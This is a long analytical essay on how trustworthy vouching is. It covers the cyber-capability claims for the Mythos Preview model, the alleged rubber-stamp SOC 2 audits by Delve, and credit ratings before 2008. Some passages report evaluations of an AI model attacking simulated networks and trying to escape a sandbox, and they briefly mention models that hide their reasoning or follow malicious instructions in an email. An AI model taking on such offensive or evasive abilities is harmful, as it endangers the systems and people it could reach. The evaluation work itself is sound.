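Only Microsoft cited a test. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a model taking Microsoft's benchmark reads reports about attackers and writes rules for detecting them. The benchmark is a useful measure of defensive skill but weak evidence of whether a model can find flaws in code. Amazon and Cisco offered testimonials. Both companies may have had good evidence from their own use, but they gave no count of flaws and no comparison with other tools. The other five statements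 described a hope, a plan, a product or a general danger.

The eight were also a selected group. If 50 organisations had tried the model and half had found it no better than their existing tools, Anthropic could still easily have found eight enthusiastic executives. The announcement would have looked the same as if all 50 had been impressed. A disappointed partner had little reason to speak up, since Anthropic decided who kept access. Nobody has shown that Anthropic suppressed a critical statement, but readers could not count the organisations that stayed quiet.

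Several statements may also have come from one source. The warnings from CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks closely resemble Anthropic's own argument that AI would make attacks more frequent and destructive. Security companies could have reached that view from their own work, but if the executives were repeating what Anthropic had told them, eight endorsements provided little more evidence than one.

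### The British government's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) received early access to Mythos Preview and, unlike most of the partners, published numbers. AISI sells no security products, and it could compare the model with earlier systems because it has run similar tests since 2023. However, it depends on developers for early access, and as a body set up to evaluate AI risks, it may be somewhat inclined to find them.

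AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model must break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks of this kind. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts.

The harder kind of test simulates a whole network, where an attack requires many steps in the right order. AISI's simulation of a company network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to finish Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system.

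AISI warned that its test networks had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This is narrower than Anthropic's main claim. Willison (2026), a widely read programmer, wrote in *14th April 2026* that the test backed up Anthropic's claims about identifying vulnerabilities. The test supported those claims only in part, because AISI's targets were weak by design. AISI had not checked any of the thousands of flaws that Anthropic reported in real software.

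A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of the model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Finished The Last Ones | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

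The differences on The Last Ones could be partly luck. If two models each finished 45% of the time and made ten attempts each, their success counts would differ by three or more in about a quarter of comparisons. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which no other model had done, and other tests also suggest that it is more capable.

Epoch AI explains that Anthropic gave its partners the newer version on 7 April, so the institute's first report covered a weaker model than the one the partners were using. Microsoft's published benchmark result and METR's later measurement also came from the early version. Tests by three separate organisations could therefore all have understated the released model's capabilities for the same reason, and their agreement would not have revealed the problem.

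The system card describes cyber tests by unnamed outside partners, who also used an early version. In their tests the model completed a company-network attack that no other model had finished, but failed a simulation of industrial equipment. It also found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a program. The first two results closely resemble AISI's, although the system card puts the human time for the network attack at over 10 hours and AISI puts it at 20. If the unnamed partners included AISI, treating the system card and AISI's post as separate confirmations would count one test twice.

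### METR and Epoch AI

Anthropic wrote in the system card that two respected organisations, METR and Epoch AI, had tested the model before release and that it had used their findings in its own risk assessment. Anthropic did not report what they found, so readers could not tell whether either organisation agreed with it.

This mattered for a claim about how Anthropic had built the model. Its models had begun to improve between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the point chosen for the change in pace. Anthropic attributed this to human research, not help from AI. Its most direct evidence was interviews with the researchers, which it also said was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". It said external reviewers had received more detail and referred readers to the passage on external testing, but that passage gives no reviewer's opinion on the question.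 Readers could easily have taken the reference as an endorsement, though nobody had published one.

Anthropic reports in the same passage that Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning task, compared with two for Opus 4.6. It attributes this test only to "additional external partners", whom it mentions after METR and Epoch, but an online note titled *METR* credits METR with the result. Anyone relying on the note would wrongly believe that METR had published the finding.

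METR published its own measurement on 8 May. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. It uses over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with six attempts at each. When METR added the early version of Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

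An outside analyst had already estimated a much larger figure in the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two*. The post started from Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours and used Anthropic's index to estimate that the horizon had since doubled 2.86 times, which gives 12 × 2^2.86, or about 87 hours. METR's tasks could neither confirm this nor rule it out, so the figure still depended on Anthropic's scores. METR has an interest in keeping its access to Anthropic's models, but it was still willing to publish a warning about a limit of its own test.

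Epoch AI's June analysis mostly compiled other people's results, combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). Some of the scores came from AISI and academic benchmarks, but others came from Anthropic, OpenAI and a security company with access to the model, so the index is a useful check on whether the claims are consistent but only partly verifies them. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting flaws, but was much less sure about its ability to find them, which Anthropic had put first.

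### Whether the warning was an advertisement

Saying that a product is too powerful to sell can make people want it. Anthropic's warning raised its reputation with companies that buy security tools, and Anthropic planned to charge partners once their free credits ran out. A developer would benefit from such a warning whether or not it was true, so the warning alone is weak evidence of the model's power.

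Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, had a chance to check the claims against his own code. He recounts in *curl up 2026 summary* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that Anthropic offered maintainers like him access through the Linux Foundation. He signed the contract, but weeks later he still had no access. Someone who already had the model then offered to scan curl for him.

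The report arrived on 6 May and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, few of which were false alarms. Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, and Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing".

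One accepted vulnerability in five is far below the 89% agreement that Anthropic had reported. If each claimed vulnerability had an 89% chance of being sound, fewer than one in a thousand scans with five claims would have one or none hold up. The gap is probably because Anthropic's figure covered selected reports from its own process, whereas Stenberg received the model's findings from someone else's scan. The 89% figure is therefore a poor guide to what other users should expect.

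Curl is a hard test, as its developers had already cleaned up much of the code with other tools. Epoch AI's suggestion that those tools had already found everything Mythos Preview would otherwise have found there seems too strong. By late May, curl's team had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities for the release that was to include the one from Mythos, and researchers, many of them using AI, were sending more than one report a day. Some of the twelve may have been found before the scan, but the model probably missed several that others found. One scan by an unnamed user also doesn't show the most the model could find. Stenberg has a personal stake, since a short list of flaws reflects well on his life's work. He acknowledged that the model might do better on other software and strongly recommends AI scanning in general.

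AISLE, a start-up that sells AI security scanning, objected on different grounds, saying that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program without a hint, and AISLE competes with Anthropic for customers.

Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's launch caused no wave of disasters. Epoch replied that some of those comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. On newer, harder tests of exploitation, the version Anthropic gave to partners did much better. The lack of a disaster is also weak evidence, because attackers need more than a capable model and defenders were fixing flaws at the same time.

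Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest model and offered free use at its own expense, which a company with an ordinary product would be less likely to do. This is the best reply to the charge that its claim about the model was marketing, and it makes the claim more believable but not more precise. Anthropic could have sincerely believed the model was dangerous, benefited from saying so, and still overestimated how much better it was at finding flaws.

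### How the claims held up

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, reported that the project's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The company added about 150 organisations to the project. Epoch AI counted such vulnerabilities in public records for 21 notable organisations and found 142% more in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May.

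The surge supports Anthropic's claim that a great many serious flaws were still undiscovered, but it doesn't show that only Mythos Preview could find them. Project Glasswing paid for an enormous amount of searching, and OpenAI had a similar programme, so older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

The closest to a fair comparison comes from Anthropic itself. Carlini and colleagues ran three models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, while Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten fully updated programs, which neither of the other models did. The test suggests that Mythos Preview was perhaps twice as good at finding weak points and far better at exploiting them, which fits Epoch's conclusion.

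Some partners later gave more informative accounts than the launch statements. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model on par with elite security researchers but said it had found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that AI models had done a year's worth of simulated attacks in under three weeks, though it was describing OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reported few false alarms, and both it and Palo Alto Networks found that the model could combine minor flaws into a serious attack. Amazon Web Services said the model was better than earlier ones. Anthropic had chosen all of these companies, but their accounts deserve more weight than the launch quotes because they had used the model on their own systems, and because Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks made statements that slightly weakened Anthropic's case.

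AISI's narrow conclusion has held up best. The newer version of the model finished both of AISI's simulated networks, and GPT-5.5 finished one, so the ability AISI had described was real and no longer unique to Anthropic. Cisco's claim of a new pace and scale fits the surge in recorded flaws, but nobody can tell how much of the surge came from the model rather than from the money spent searching.

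Wider availability did less to settle the question than it had for o3. In June Anthropic released a successor in two forms, which it describes as configurations of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners without the relevant safeguards. Outside testers could therefore use the new model but not its disputed abilities. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 passed about 8% of the tasks in one general test to an older model, and that testers could not independently evaluate Mythos 5 at all.

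In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access that security teams can apply for. People outside the original partnership can now test its stronger cyber abilities, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

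## Delve and the security reports sold to AI startups

Anthropic's partners vouched for Mythos Preview in a sentence or two each. A start-up that wants to sell AI software to a bank or a hospital needs a more formal endorsement, because it will hold the customer's data and has little track record. In the United States it usually offers a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on how well the start-up protects data. In March 2026, former clients of Delve, a company that helped AI start-ups get these reports quickly, alleged that Delve had been writing the accountants' conclusions itself.

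### What a SOC 2 report is

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. Controls are the measures a company uses to protect data, such as cutting off a departing employee's access. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for these reports, which date from 2011. An examination can cover up to five areas: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which means handling data correctly, but a company may choose security alone. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report covers whether they worked over a period of months.

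A SOC 2 report is an opinion signed by a certified public accountant (CPA). Sellers often call it a certification, but Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, explains in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that it is not one. State law reserves the work for licensed CPAs, and the report is supposed to give as much assurance as an audit of a company's accounts.

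The company being audited describes its own systems and lists its controls, often with an adviser's help. The auditor must then design the tests, examine the evidence and write up the results. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns accountants against any business arrangement that limits their freedom to set the scope and timing of their work, obtain evidence or report deficiencies.

Buyers ask for these reports because they cannot inspect every supplier, and one examination can serve all of a supplier's customers. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* notes that meeting security standards can decide who wins a contract with a large company or a government. *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing deals* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Scytale, which sells compliance help, sent a truck with an LED screen around New York's Tech Week to tell founders that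 their prospects had just asked for SOC 2. Scytale has an obvious interest in that message, but AI companies do advertise their reports. LiteLLM, an open-source project that connects software to many AI models, listed SOC 2 and ISO 27001, another security standard, on its web page for business customers.

Dozens of companies now sell software that gathers the evidence for an examination. Most are not accounting firms and cannot sign a report, so some refer clients to accountants they work with. The client pays for its own examination, as bond issuers paid rating agencies before 2008 and factories in Gujarat paid their pollution auditors. With these referrals, the auditor may also depend on a software vendor for business, and that vendor has promised the client a quick pass.

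### The allegations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after dropping out of MIT. The company joined the start-up programme Y Combinator and in July 2025 raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million. In January 2026 Kocalar told Inc. that Delve had over 1,000 customers.

In December 2025 hundreds of Delve's clients received an anonymous email saying that the company had left a spreadsheet with links to confidential draft reports open to the public. Several clients compared notes and published their findings in March as DeepDelver in *Delve* (2026). They alleged that Delve did most of the work that a client and its auditor are supposed to divide between them for a SOC 2 report.

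| Part of the report | Who should write it | Who wrote it, according to DeepDelver |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's opinion | The auditor | Delve, with the same conclusion in every report |
| Company's statement that the report is accurate | The company, usually from a template | The client signed a template |
| Description of the systems | The company, sometimes with help | Delve, apart from a few paragraphs and two diagrams |
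| List of controls | The company, often with an adviser | Delve, with the same list for every client |
| Tests and their results | The auditor | Delve |

Some of the drafts already contained the auditor's verdict and test results while the client's description and signature were still blank. One draft had one audit firm's cover and another firm's licence number. DeepDelver compared drafts for two clients, Ziina and Cluely, with their final reports and found no change in the text.

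According to the group, Delve's software also let clients click to accept prewritten evidence of things that had never happened, including minutes of a board meeting, three simulated security incidents and a list of ten risks. Delve allegedly marked training and background checks as complete for employees whom one client had forgotten to enrol. Each client could publish a "trust page", a web page listing its security measures, before doing any work. The group examined 322 such pages for clients with only a SOC 2 report and found the same 51 measures on all but one.

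The most quoted figure, that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were near-identical, comes from a text search. DeepDelver searched for a clumsy sentence about security software and found it in 493 files. Blasting News' *Delve si separa da Y Combinator tra le accuse* (2026) described the reports as 99.8% identical, but the search didn't measure their overall similarity. The sentence also comes from the description of the audited company's systems, where software vendors may legitimately supply wording. Some of the files were test entries, so the 494 files don't represent 494 companies.

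The test results are much more damaging, because DeepDelver found them to be the same in all 259 Type II reports, down to a missing word in a sentence about security incidents. According to every report, the client had lost no customers and made no significant changes to staff roles during the period, so the auditor could not test the related controls. If each company had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers for those months, the chance that all 259 would do so is about two in a million.

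DeepDelver also said that over 99% of Delve's clients in the previous six months had gone through two firms, Accorp for SOC 2 and Gradient for ISO 27001. The group believes that both belong to one operation based in India, although Delve advertised American auditors. The auditors' location is not evidence of bad work, but if the two firms are connected, a client with documents from both only appeared to have been vouched for by two separate auditors.

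### Delve's answer, and what others have established

After the December leak, Kaushik wrote to clients that the accusations were false and the clients' reports were valid. He confirmed that the exposed document was Delve's own and contained links to draft audit reports. On 20 March, according to TechInformed, Delve said that it does not conduct audits, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers can use their own auditor. It described the pre-filled material as standard templates for clients to adapt.

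This defence works better for the policies and system descriptions than for the test results. Even if an outside firm signed every report, as Delve says, Delve could still have written those reports. The signatures also don't show whether the auditors studied each client for weeks or never opened the files.

In April Kaushik said that a malicious actor had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it for a smear campaign. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* quotes his complaint of "fabricated claims" and selective screenshots, and his claim that the accusers ignored more than 600 automated tests. He conceded that "we grew too fast and fell short of our own standard", and offered every customer a free new audit and a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in. Even if he is right about the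 accuser's motives, the documents could be genuine. DeepDelver made the leaked files available for download, so anyone could repeat the text search without trusting an anonymous author. The group's accounts of being a client are harder to check.

Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory in early April. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, told members in a leaked message that founders have to trust each other and "when that trust breaks down, there's really only one thing to do." Shortly before the removal, DeepDelver had published a second post accusing Delve of selling another Y Combinator company's open-source software as its own work. Delve replied that the licence permitted commercial use and that it had substantially rebuilt the software. The removal is poor evidence about the audits, since Y Combinator may have acted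 mainly over the software. Insight Partners, which led the $32 million investment, deleted its post about Delve and later restored it.

In April, Captain Compliance, which sells competing services, found no confirmed lawsuit or regulatory action. Chio (2026) still called the allegations unproven on 21 May in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*. Chio runs a company that helps businesses assess their suppliers, so he had little commercial reason to play down the allegations.

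The AICPA changed how it checks accounting firms that do SOC 2 work, without naming Delve. These firms undergo peer review, in which other accountants examine samples of their work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the AICPA told reviewers in May that examining one SOC 2 file per firm is often not enough. Where reviewers see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, they may now compare about five files, and should treat identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests across files as a failure to meet professional standards. From 1 June the institute planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early. The changes show that it took the general problem seriously, but not that it had reached a finding about Delve or its auditors.

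### How trust in Delve spread

DeepDelver's author had doubts before signing. Delve had cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 after learning that the client was considering a competitor, while adding ISO 27001 and 200 hours of penetration testing. Even if the whole fee had gone to the testing, it would have paid only $30 an hour and left nothing for an auditor. But Delve's salespeople kept mentioning well-known clients, including Lovable, which makes an AI tool for building software. The author decided that if Delve was "good enough for companies like Lovable", it had to be doing something right.

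Lovable's report, however, came from a different auditor, Prescient Assurance. DeepDelver obtained a copy and found that the tests and conclusions were specific to Lovable, although Delve had supplied its usual description and board minutes. Lovable's choice of Delve was therefore not evidence about the reports that most clients received. DeepDelver alleges that Delve used good auditors and outside consultants only for clients whose complaints or public profile threatened Delve's business. If so, the clients Delve advertised had the least typical experience.

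Investors' backing had a similar weakness. Y Combinator and Insight Partners had invested in Delve, which is some evidence that they thought it would grow. But a company can grow quickly by selling audits that are easy to pass, so an investor may be right about its prospects without ever learning whether its audits are sound.

Clients then used the reports and trust pages to reassure their own customers. According to Chio, at least one publicly traded company reportedly told investors in official filings that it was "SOC 2 Type II audited", based on a Delve report. Delve told an unhappy client that practically all Fortune 500 companies accepted its reports. Buyers accepted the reports because an auditor had signed them, and Delve cited that acceptance as proof that the audits were good. In Goldman's terms, these buyers were non-discriminating reflectors, because they accepted Delve's reports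 as readily as they would have accepted sound ones.

### One failure, hundreds of doubtful reports

If the allegations are true, a Delve report is no evidence either way about its owner's security, because a client with excellent controls may have received the same text as everyone else. Buyers would have to disregard the reports of all Delve clients.

Suppose a company has 20 software suppliers, each with a SOC 2 report, and any given auditor has a 5% chance of being worthless. If the suppliers all use different auditors whose failures are independent, the company should expect one worthless report, and the chance of five or more is about 1 in 400. If they all use the same auditor, the expected number is still one, but there is a 95% chance that no report is worthless and a 5% chance that all 20 are. Most companies could replace or examine one supplier themselves, but few could do that for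 20 in the same month.

Choosing suppliers with different auditors would not have helped a buyer much if Delve wrote all the reports. The draft with one firm's cover and another firm's licence number suggests how Delve could have written reports for several firms. A buyer comparing the covers would have counted two independent auditors. Even Prescient, which DeepDelver regards as a serious firm that Delve probably misled, received the same board minutes that every other client had.

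Replacing the reports also takes time. A Type II report covers a period, typically three months for Delve's clients, so a company starting again would have to wait at least that long for a new one. Clients could get a Type I report faster, but it would offer less evidence. Delve's free audits would come from a "new auditor network" that Delve had assembled, so a cautious buyer might prefer an auditor with no connection to Delve.

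The clients suffer most of the harm. KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* points out that auditors have a professional duty to remain independent, but the organisation under audit loses credibility when they fail to do so. The damage could be worse for companies that handle medical records. US health-privacy law (HIPAA) requires actual safeguards, and IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) quotes a security adviser's warning that some clients could face criminal liability if their paperwork proves false.

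### LiteLLM, Context AI and coincidence

Soon after the allegations appeared, attackers put malware into LiteLLM, which had obtained its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 documents through Delve. Apostol reports in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that the malware stole login details and arrived through a compromised software component. Investigators suspected the attack began with Trivy, a security tool that many other projects use. LiteLLM then dropped Delve.

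In April the cloud company Vercel disclosed a breach. The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through AI tool* reports that attackers compromised Context.ai, an AI tool used by a Vercel employee, and took over the employee's work account. Context AI confirmed that it had once used Delve and said it was seeking new certificates elsewhere.

Nobody has shown that attackers exploited a weakness that a proper audit would have found, so the known facts don't support the headline of Whalesbook's *Delve Security Lapses Lead to Client Data Breaches, Customer Exodus*, which blames Delve for these incidents. TechInformed treats the malware and the dispute over Delve's audits as separate matters. An honest auditor might have noticed that LiteLLM had poor control over outside code, or might have passed LiteLLM anyway, because auditors test a fixed list of controls and cannot inspect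 every component.

Delve also had so many clients that some would have suffered breaches anyway. If each of 1,000 young software companies had a 2% chance per year of a publicly reported breach, about three would report one in any two months. Reporters were also looking for Delve clients after March, and would have been less likely to mention the certifier when covering an ordinary breach. Showing a causal link would require a comparison with similar companies that used other certifiers, or a detailed account of how the attackers got in.

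The two cases show why the quality of supplier checks matters. Vercel had a breach because one employee had connected a tool from Context AI, a much smaller company, to a work account.

### Why nobody checked, and what a cheap check would have found

Start-ups and their customers both had reasons to leave the report unread. DeepDelver spent about four hours on the whole process, plus two hours for each employee, and later needed more than 200 hours to do it properly. A start-up that took the slower route might lose a contract to one that hadn't. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* says purchasing departments may value speed over rigour, and may assume that a supplier with a strong reputation knows what it is doing. DeepDelver found that many large companies never opened the report and only recorded that it existed.

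Other buyers did check, sending questionnaires and asking for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment. The author's company could not answer honestly without endangering the sale, and it lost several deals this way. But those buyers had no reason to tell anyone else what they had found, and the company had a strong reason to keep quiet, so one buyer's discovery did not protect the next. The author admits that the company said nothing when Delve's software gave a customer false answers.

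SOC 2 reports are also confidential, available only to parties with a reason to see them. A buyer needed at least two Delve clients among its suppliers to compare their reports. In the leaked files, two reports drawn at random had a 99.6% chance of sharing the clumsy sentence. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published a month before the allegations, doesn't name Delve but quotes the auditor Terry O'Brien on some mass-produced reports: "You can compare any five of their reports, and they're all exactly the same."

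Shared wording alone could mislead, because honest firms also reuse standard text. A comparison of reports should cover details that ought to differ between companies, such as the number of employees sampled, the exceptions found and whether any staff had changed jobs. Two Delve reports would have matched on all the test results, and a third matching report would have made coincidence very hard to believe. Trust pages were public, so anyone could have opened a few and seen the same 51 measures.

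Peer reviewers who compare reports can catch copied text, but they will miss forgeries if a language model writes 500 different reports with plausible variations. IANS suggests that clients pick five to ten controls at random and confirm that current evidence exists for each. A buyer could demand the same check of a supplier. DeepDelver alleges that clients had not implemented more than half of the measures on their trust pages. If half were false, five random checks would find at least one false entry about 97% of the time. Varying the text would not help a forger pass these checks, which require evidence such as a real penetration test or backup log.

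Peer review also covers only accounting firms that have enrolled. Pawlicki says that licensed accountants who sign fraudulent reports outside the system, and unlicensed people posing as accountants, are breaking state law, but enforcement depends on someone reporting them. The AICPA is also considering a badge for firms that meet a quality standard, which would add another layer of vouching for buyers to rely on. Its members earn money from SOC 2 and compete with cheap providers, so the AICPA has an interest in higher standards as well as a duty to enforce them.

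### What an honest report leaves out about AI

A SOC 2 report is about how a company looks after data. If a start-up sells hospitals an AI tool that writes up doctors' notes, an honest auditor could confirm that the company encrypts the notes, limits who can read them and can restore its backups, even if the model sometimes invents a drug dose. The hospital would not learn about the invented doses from the report. A normal SOC 2 examination also does not cover the capability and risk claims that METR and AISI examine, such as whether a model can help with a cyberattack, hides its reasoning or follows malicious instructions in an email.

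DeepDelver found that Accorp had signed Type II reports as covering all five areas when they contained tests only for security. One was for Duos Edge, a subsidiary of a Nasdaq-listed company. Duos Edge had written its own detailed description of its systems but received the same tests and results as everyone else. A buyer relying on one of these reports would have had no test results for processing integrity, the area closest to whether an AI product works properly.

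Security controls do affect AI risk where they protect the model itself from theft. But a company decides which systems its report describes, so it can have a clean report on its customer database without any test of how it protects its models. ISO 42001, a newer standard, concerns how organisations manage AI, but it sets requirements for policies and procedures, which a company can meet without an outsider testing what its model does. According to DeepDelver, Delve's software didn't support the standard, so clients who wanted it had to work through the requirements by hand with outside consultants.

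## Bond ratings before 2008 and pollution audits in Gujarat

The allegations against Delve are recent and unproven. Finance and environmental regulation offer older cases in which a company chose and paid the party that vouched for it. In both fields, researchers have compared what the raters and auditors reported with what turned out to be true.

The arrangement may soon become common in AI. Several American proposals would have the government license private bodies to certify AI developers, and AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay their certifiers. Critics can point to the credit-rating agencies, which gave their highest grade to hundreds of billions of dollars of mortgage debt shortly before the 2007–2008 financial crisis.

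### How issuers chose and paid the agencies

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a debt is to be repaid, on a scale with triple-A at the top. The company selling the debt, called the issuer, pays for the rating, and investors rely on it.

To make a mortgage security, a bank bundled many home loans and sold claims on the borrowers' payments in layers called tranches. Holders of the top tranche were paid first, and holders of the bottom tranche took the first losses. Issuers designed the top tranches to get triple-A ratings, according to a 2010 statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

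The lower tranches formed a cushion that protected the top one, and the agency decided how thick that cushion had to be. A thinner cushion let the issuer sell more of the pool as triple-A debt, on which it paid less interest. An issuer could show its plan to several agencies, learn roughly what each would require, and hire the most lenient, a practice known as rating shopping. An agency that insisted on a thicker cushion could lose the fee, until a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general required issuers to pay upfront.

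Shopping for ratings makes them too generous even if every agency is honest. Suppose the right cushion is 20% of the pool, and three agencies estimate it independently, each with a typical error of 4 percentage points either way. If the issuer hires whichever agency asks for the smallest cushion, the cushion will average about 17%.

A second rating gives no protection if both agencies make the same mistake, or if both lower their standards to win business. Otherwise it should help, because an issuer that hires the two most lenient of the three agencies must still satisfy the stricter of those two. That agency's estimate is the middle of the three, which is right on average. Most of the complex mortgage deals had at least two ratings, but the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the official American report on the crisis, notes that the agencies' views "tended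 to be in sync".

There is some evidence that they did lower them. According to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody's Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (2010), former analysts at Moody's, one of the largest agencies, blamed its pursuit of market share for the poor performance of its mortgage ratings. Former employees may have grudges, but two statistical studies support the same conclusion. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises both.

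Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside a single rating agency. The team that monitored existing securities judged them more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, so the agency had better judgement available than the ratings it sold. The size of the gap between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia studied companies rated by both an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The two ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, which is hard to explain by different methods alone.

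### The downgrades

Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's preliminary staff report, *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. The Commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, said in a 2010 statement reproduced in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony* that Moody's gave 42,625 mortgage securities its top rating, triple-A, in those years, including 9,029 in 2006, or more than 30 every working day. Only four American corporations had the same rating when he spoke.

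Moody's gave triple-A ratings to $869 billion of securities in 2006, and 83% of those securities later lost the rating. An agency downgrades a security when it thinks repayment has become less certain, so some of them may still have paid in full. Mortgage defaults began to rise sharply in 2006, so the figure probably makes Moody's whole record look worse than it was. But investors bought triple-A securities because they were supposed to survive a bad year.

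### One assumption behind the ratings and the guarantees

Fees can explain why an agency might be too generous, but not why companies that stood to lose their own money made the same mistake. The explanation lies mostly in a type of security called the collateralised debt obligation, or CDO.

The lower tranches of mortgage securities were hard to sell. Banks bought these tranches, often rated BBB, from many different deals, pooled them, and issued new tranches backed by the pool. The agencies rated most of the new tranches triple-A, reasoning that if one BBB security went bad, the next was very unlikely to go bad at the same time.

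The risk of a pool's top tranche depends heavily on whether the securities in the pool fail independently. Suppose a pool holds 100 securities, each with a 5% chance of becoming worthless, and the top tranche loses money only if more than 20 fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 50 million. Now suppose there is a 5% chance of a national housing slump, in which each security has a 62% chance of failing, and that in normal times each has a 2% chance. Each security still has a 5% chance of failing overall, but the top tranche will almost certainly lose money in a slump, so its risk is now about 1 in 20.

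House prices fell, and borrowers defaulted in large numbers across the country. Investors who thought they were protected against this had often bought their protection from companies that relied on the same reasoning. The insurer AIG sold credit default swaps, contracts in which it promised to reimburse holders of CDO tranches for their losses. The specialist bond insurers Ambac and MBIA also guaranteed the debt. The Commission found that all three had "believed their own models", and that they and the banks that kept the top tranches suffered some of the greatest losses.

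A guarantee ought to be better evidence than a paid opinion, because a guarantor who is wrong has to pay. The guarantors' willingness to take the risk did show that they thought the securities were safe. But they thought so for the same reason as the agencies, so an investor holding a triple-A security with a guarantee had one opinion, not two. (AIG's commitment was a weaker signal still, since the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that its senior managers did not know the terms and risks of what it had promised.)

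The guarantee was also likely to fail when the investor needed it. If a security has a 5% chance of failing and its guarantor has an independent 5% chance of going bankrupt, the investor loses only when both happen, about 1 time in 400. If the same slump causes both failures, the investor loses 1 time in 20, as though there were no guarantee. Insurers of AI developers could have the same problem if one model's failure leads to claims from many customers at once.

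In the 1990s bond insurers did their own analysis of mortgage deals before backing them, and informed investors such as insurance companies bought the tranches. CDO managers then outbid those investors. The analyst Mark Adelson told the Commission that the bond insurers had "just backed away" from the market, and that those who replaced them were mostly not mortgage professionals. One of the new managers, Wing Chau, said that he relied on the rating agencies and that the stability of their ratings had lulled him. Much of the strong demand for BBB tranches came from managers following the ratings, but a buyer could easily have taken it for the judgement of many investors.

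The banks and their supervisors did little to test the assumption. Michael Lamont, who helped run Deutsche Bank's CDO business, said it was not his job to decide whether the agencies' models were right. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reports that supervisors saw early on that CDOs and credit default swaps could concentrate risk but concluded that Wall Street knew what it was doing.

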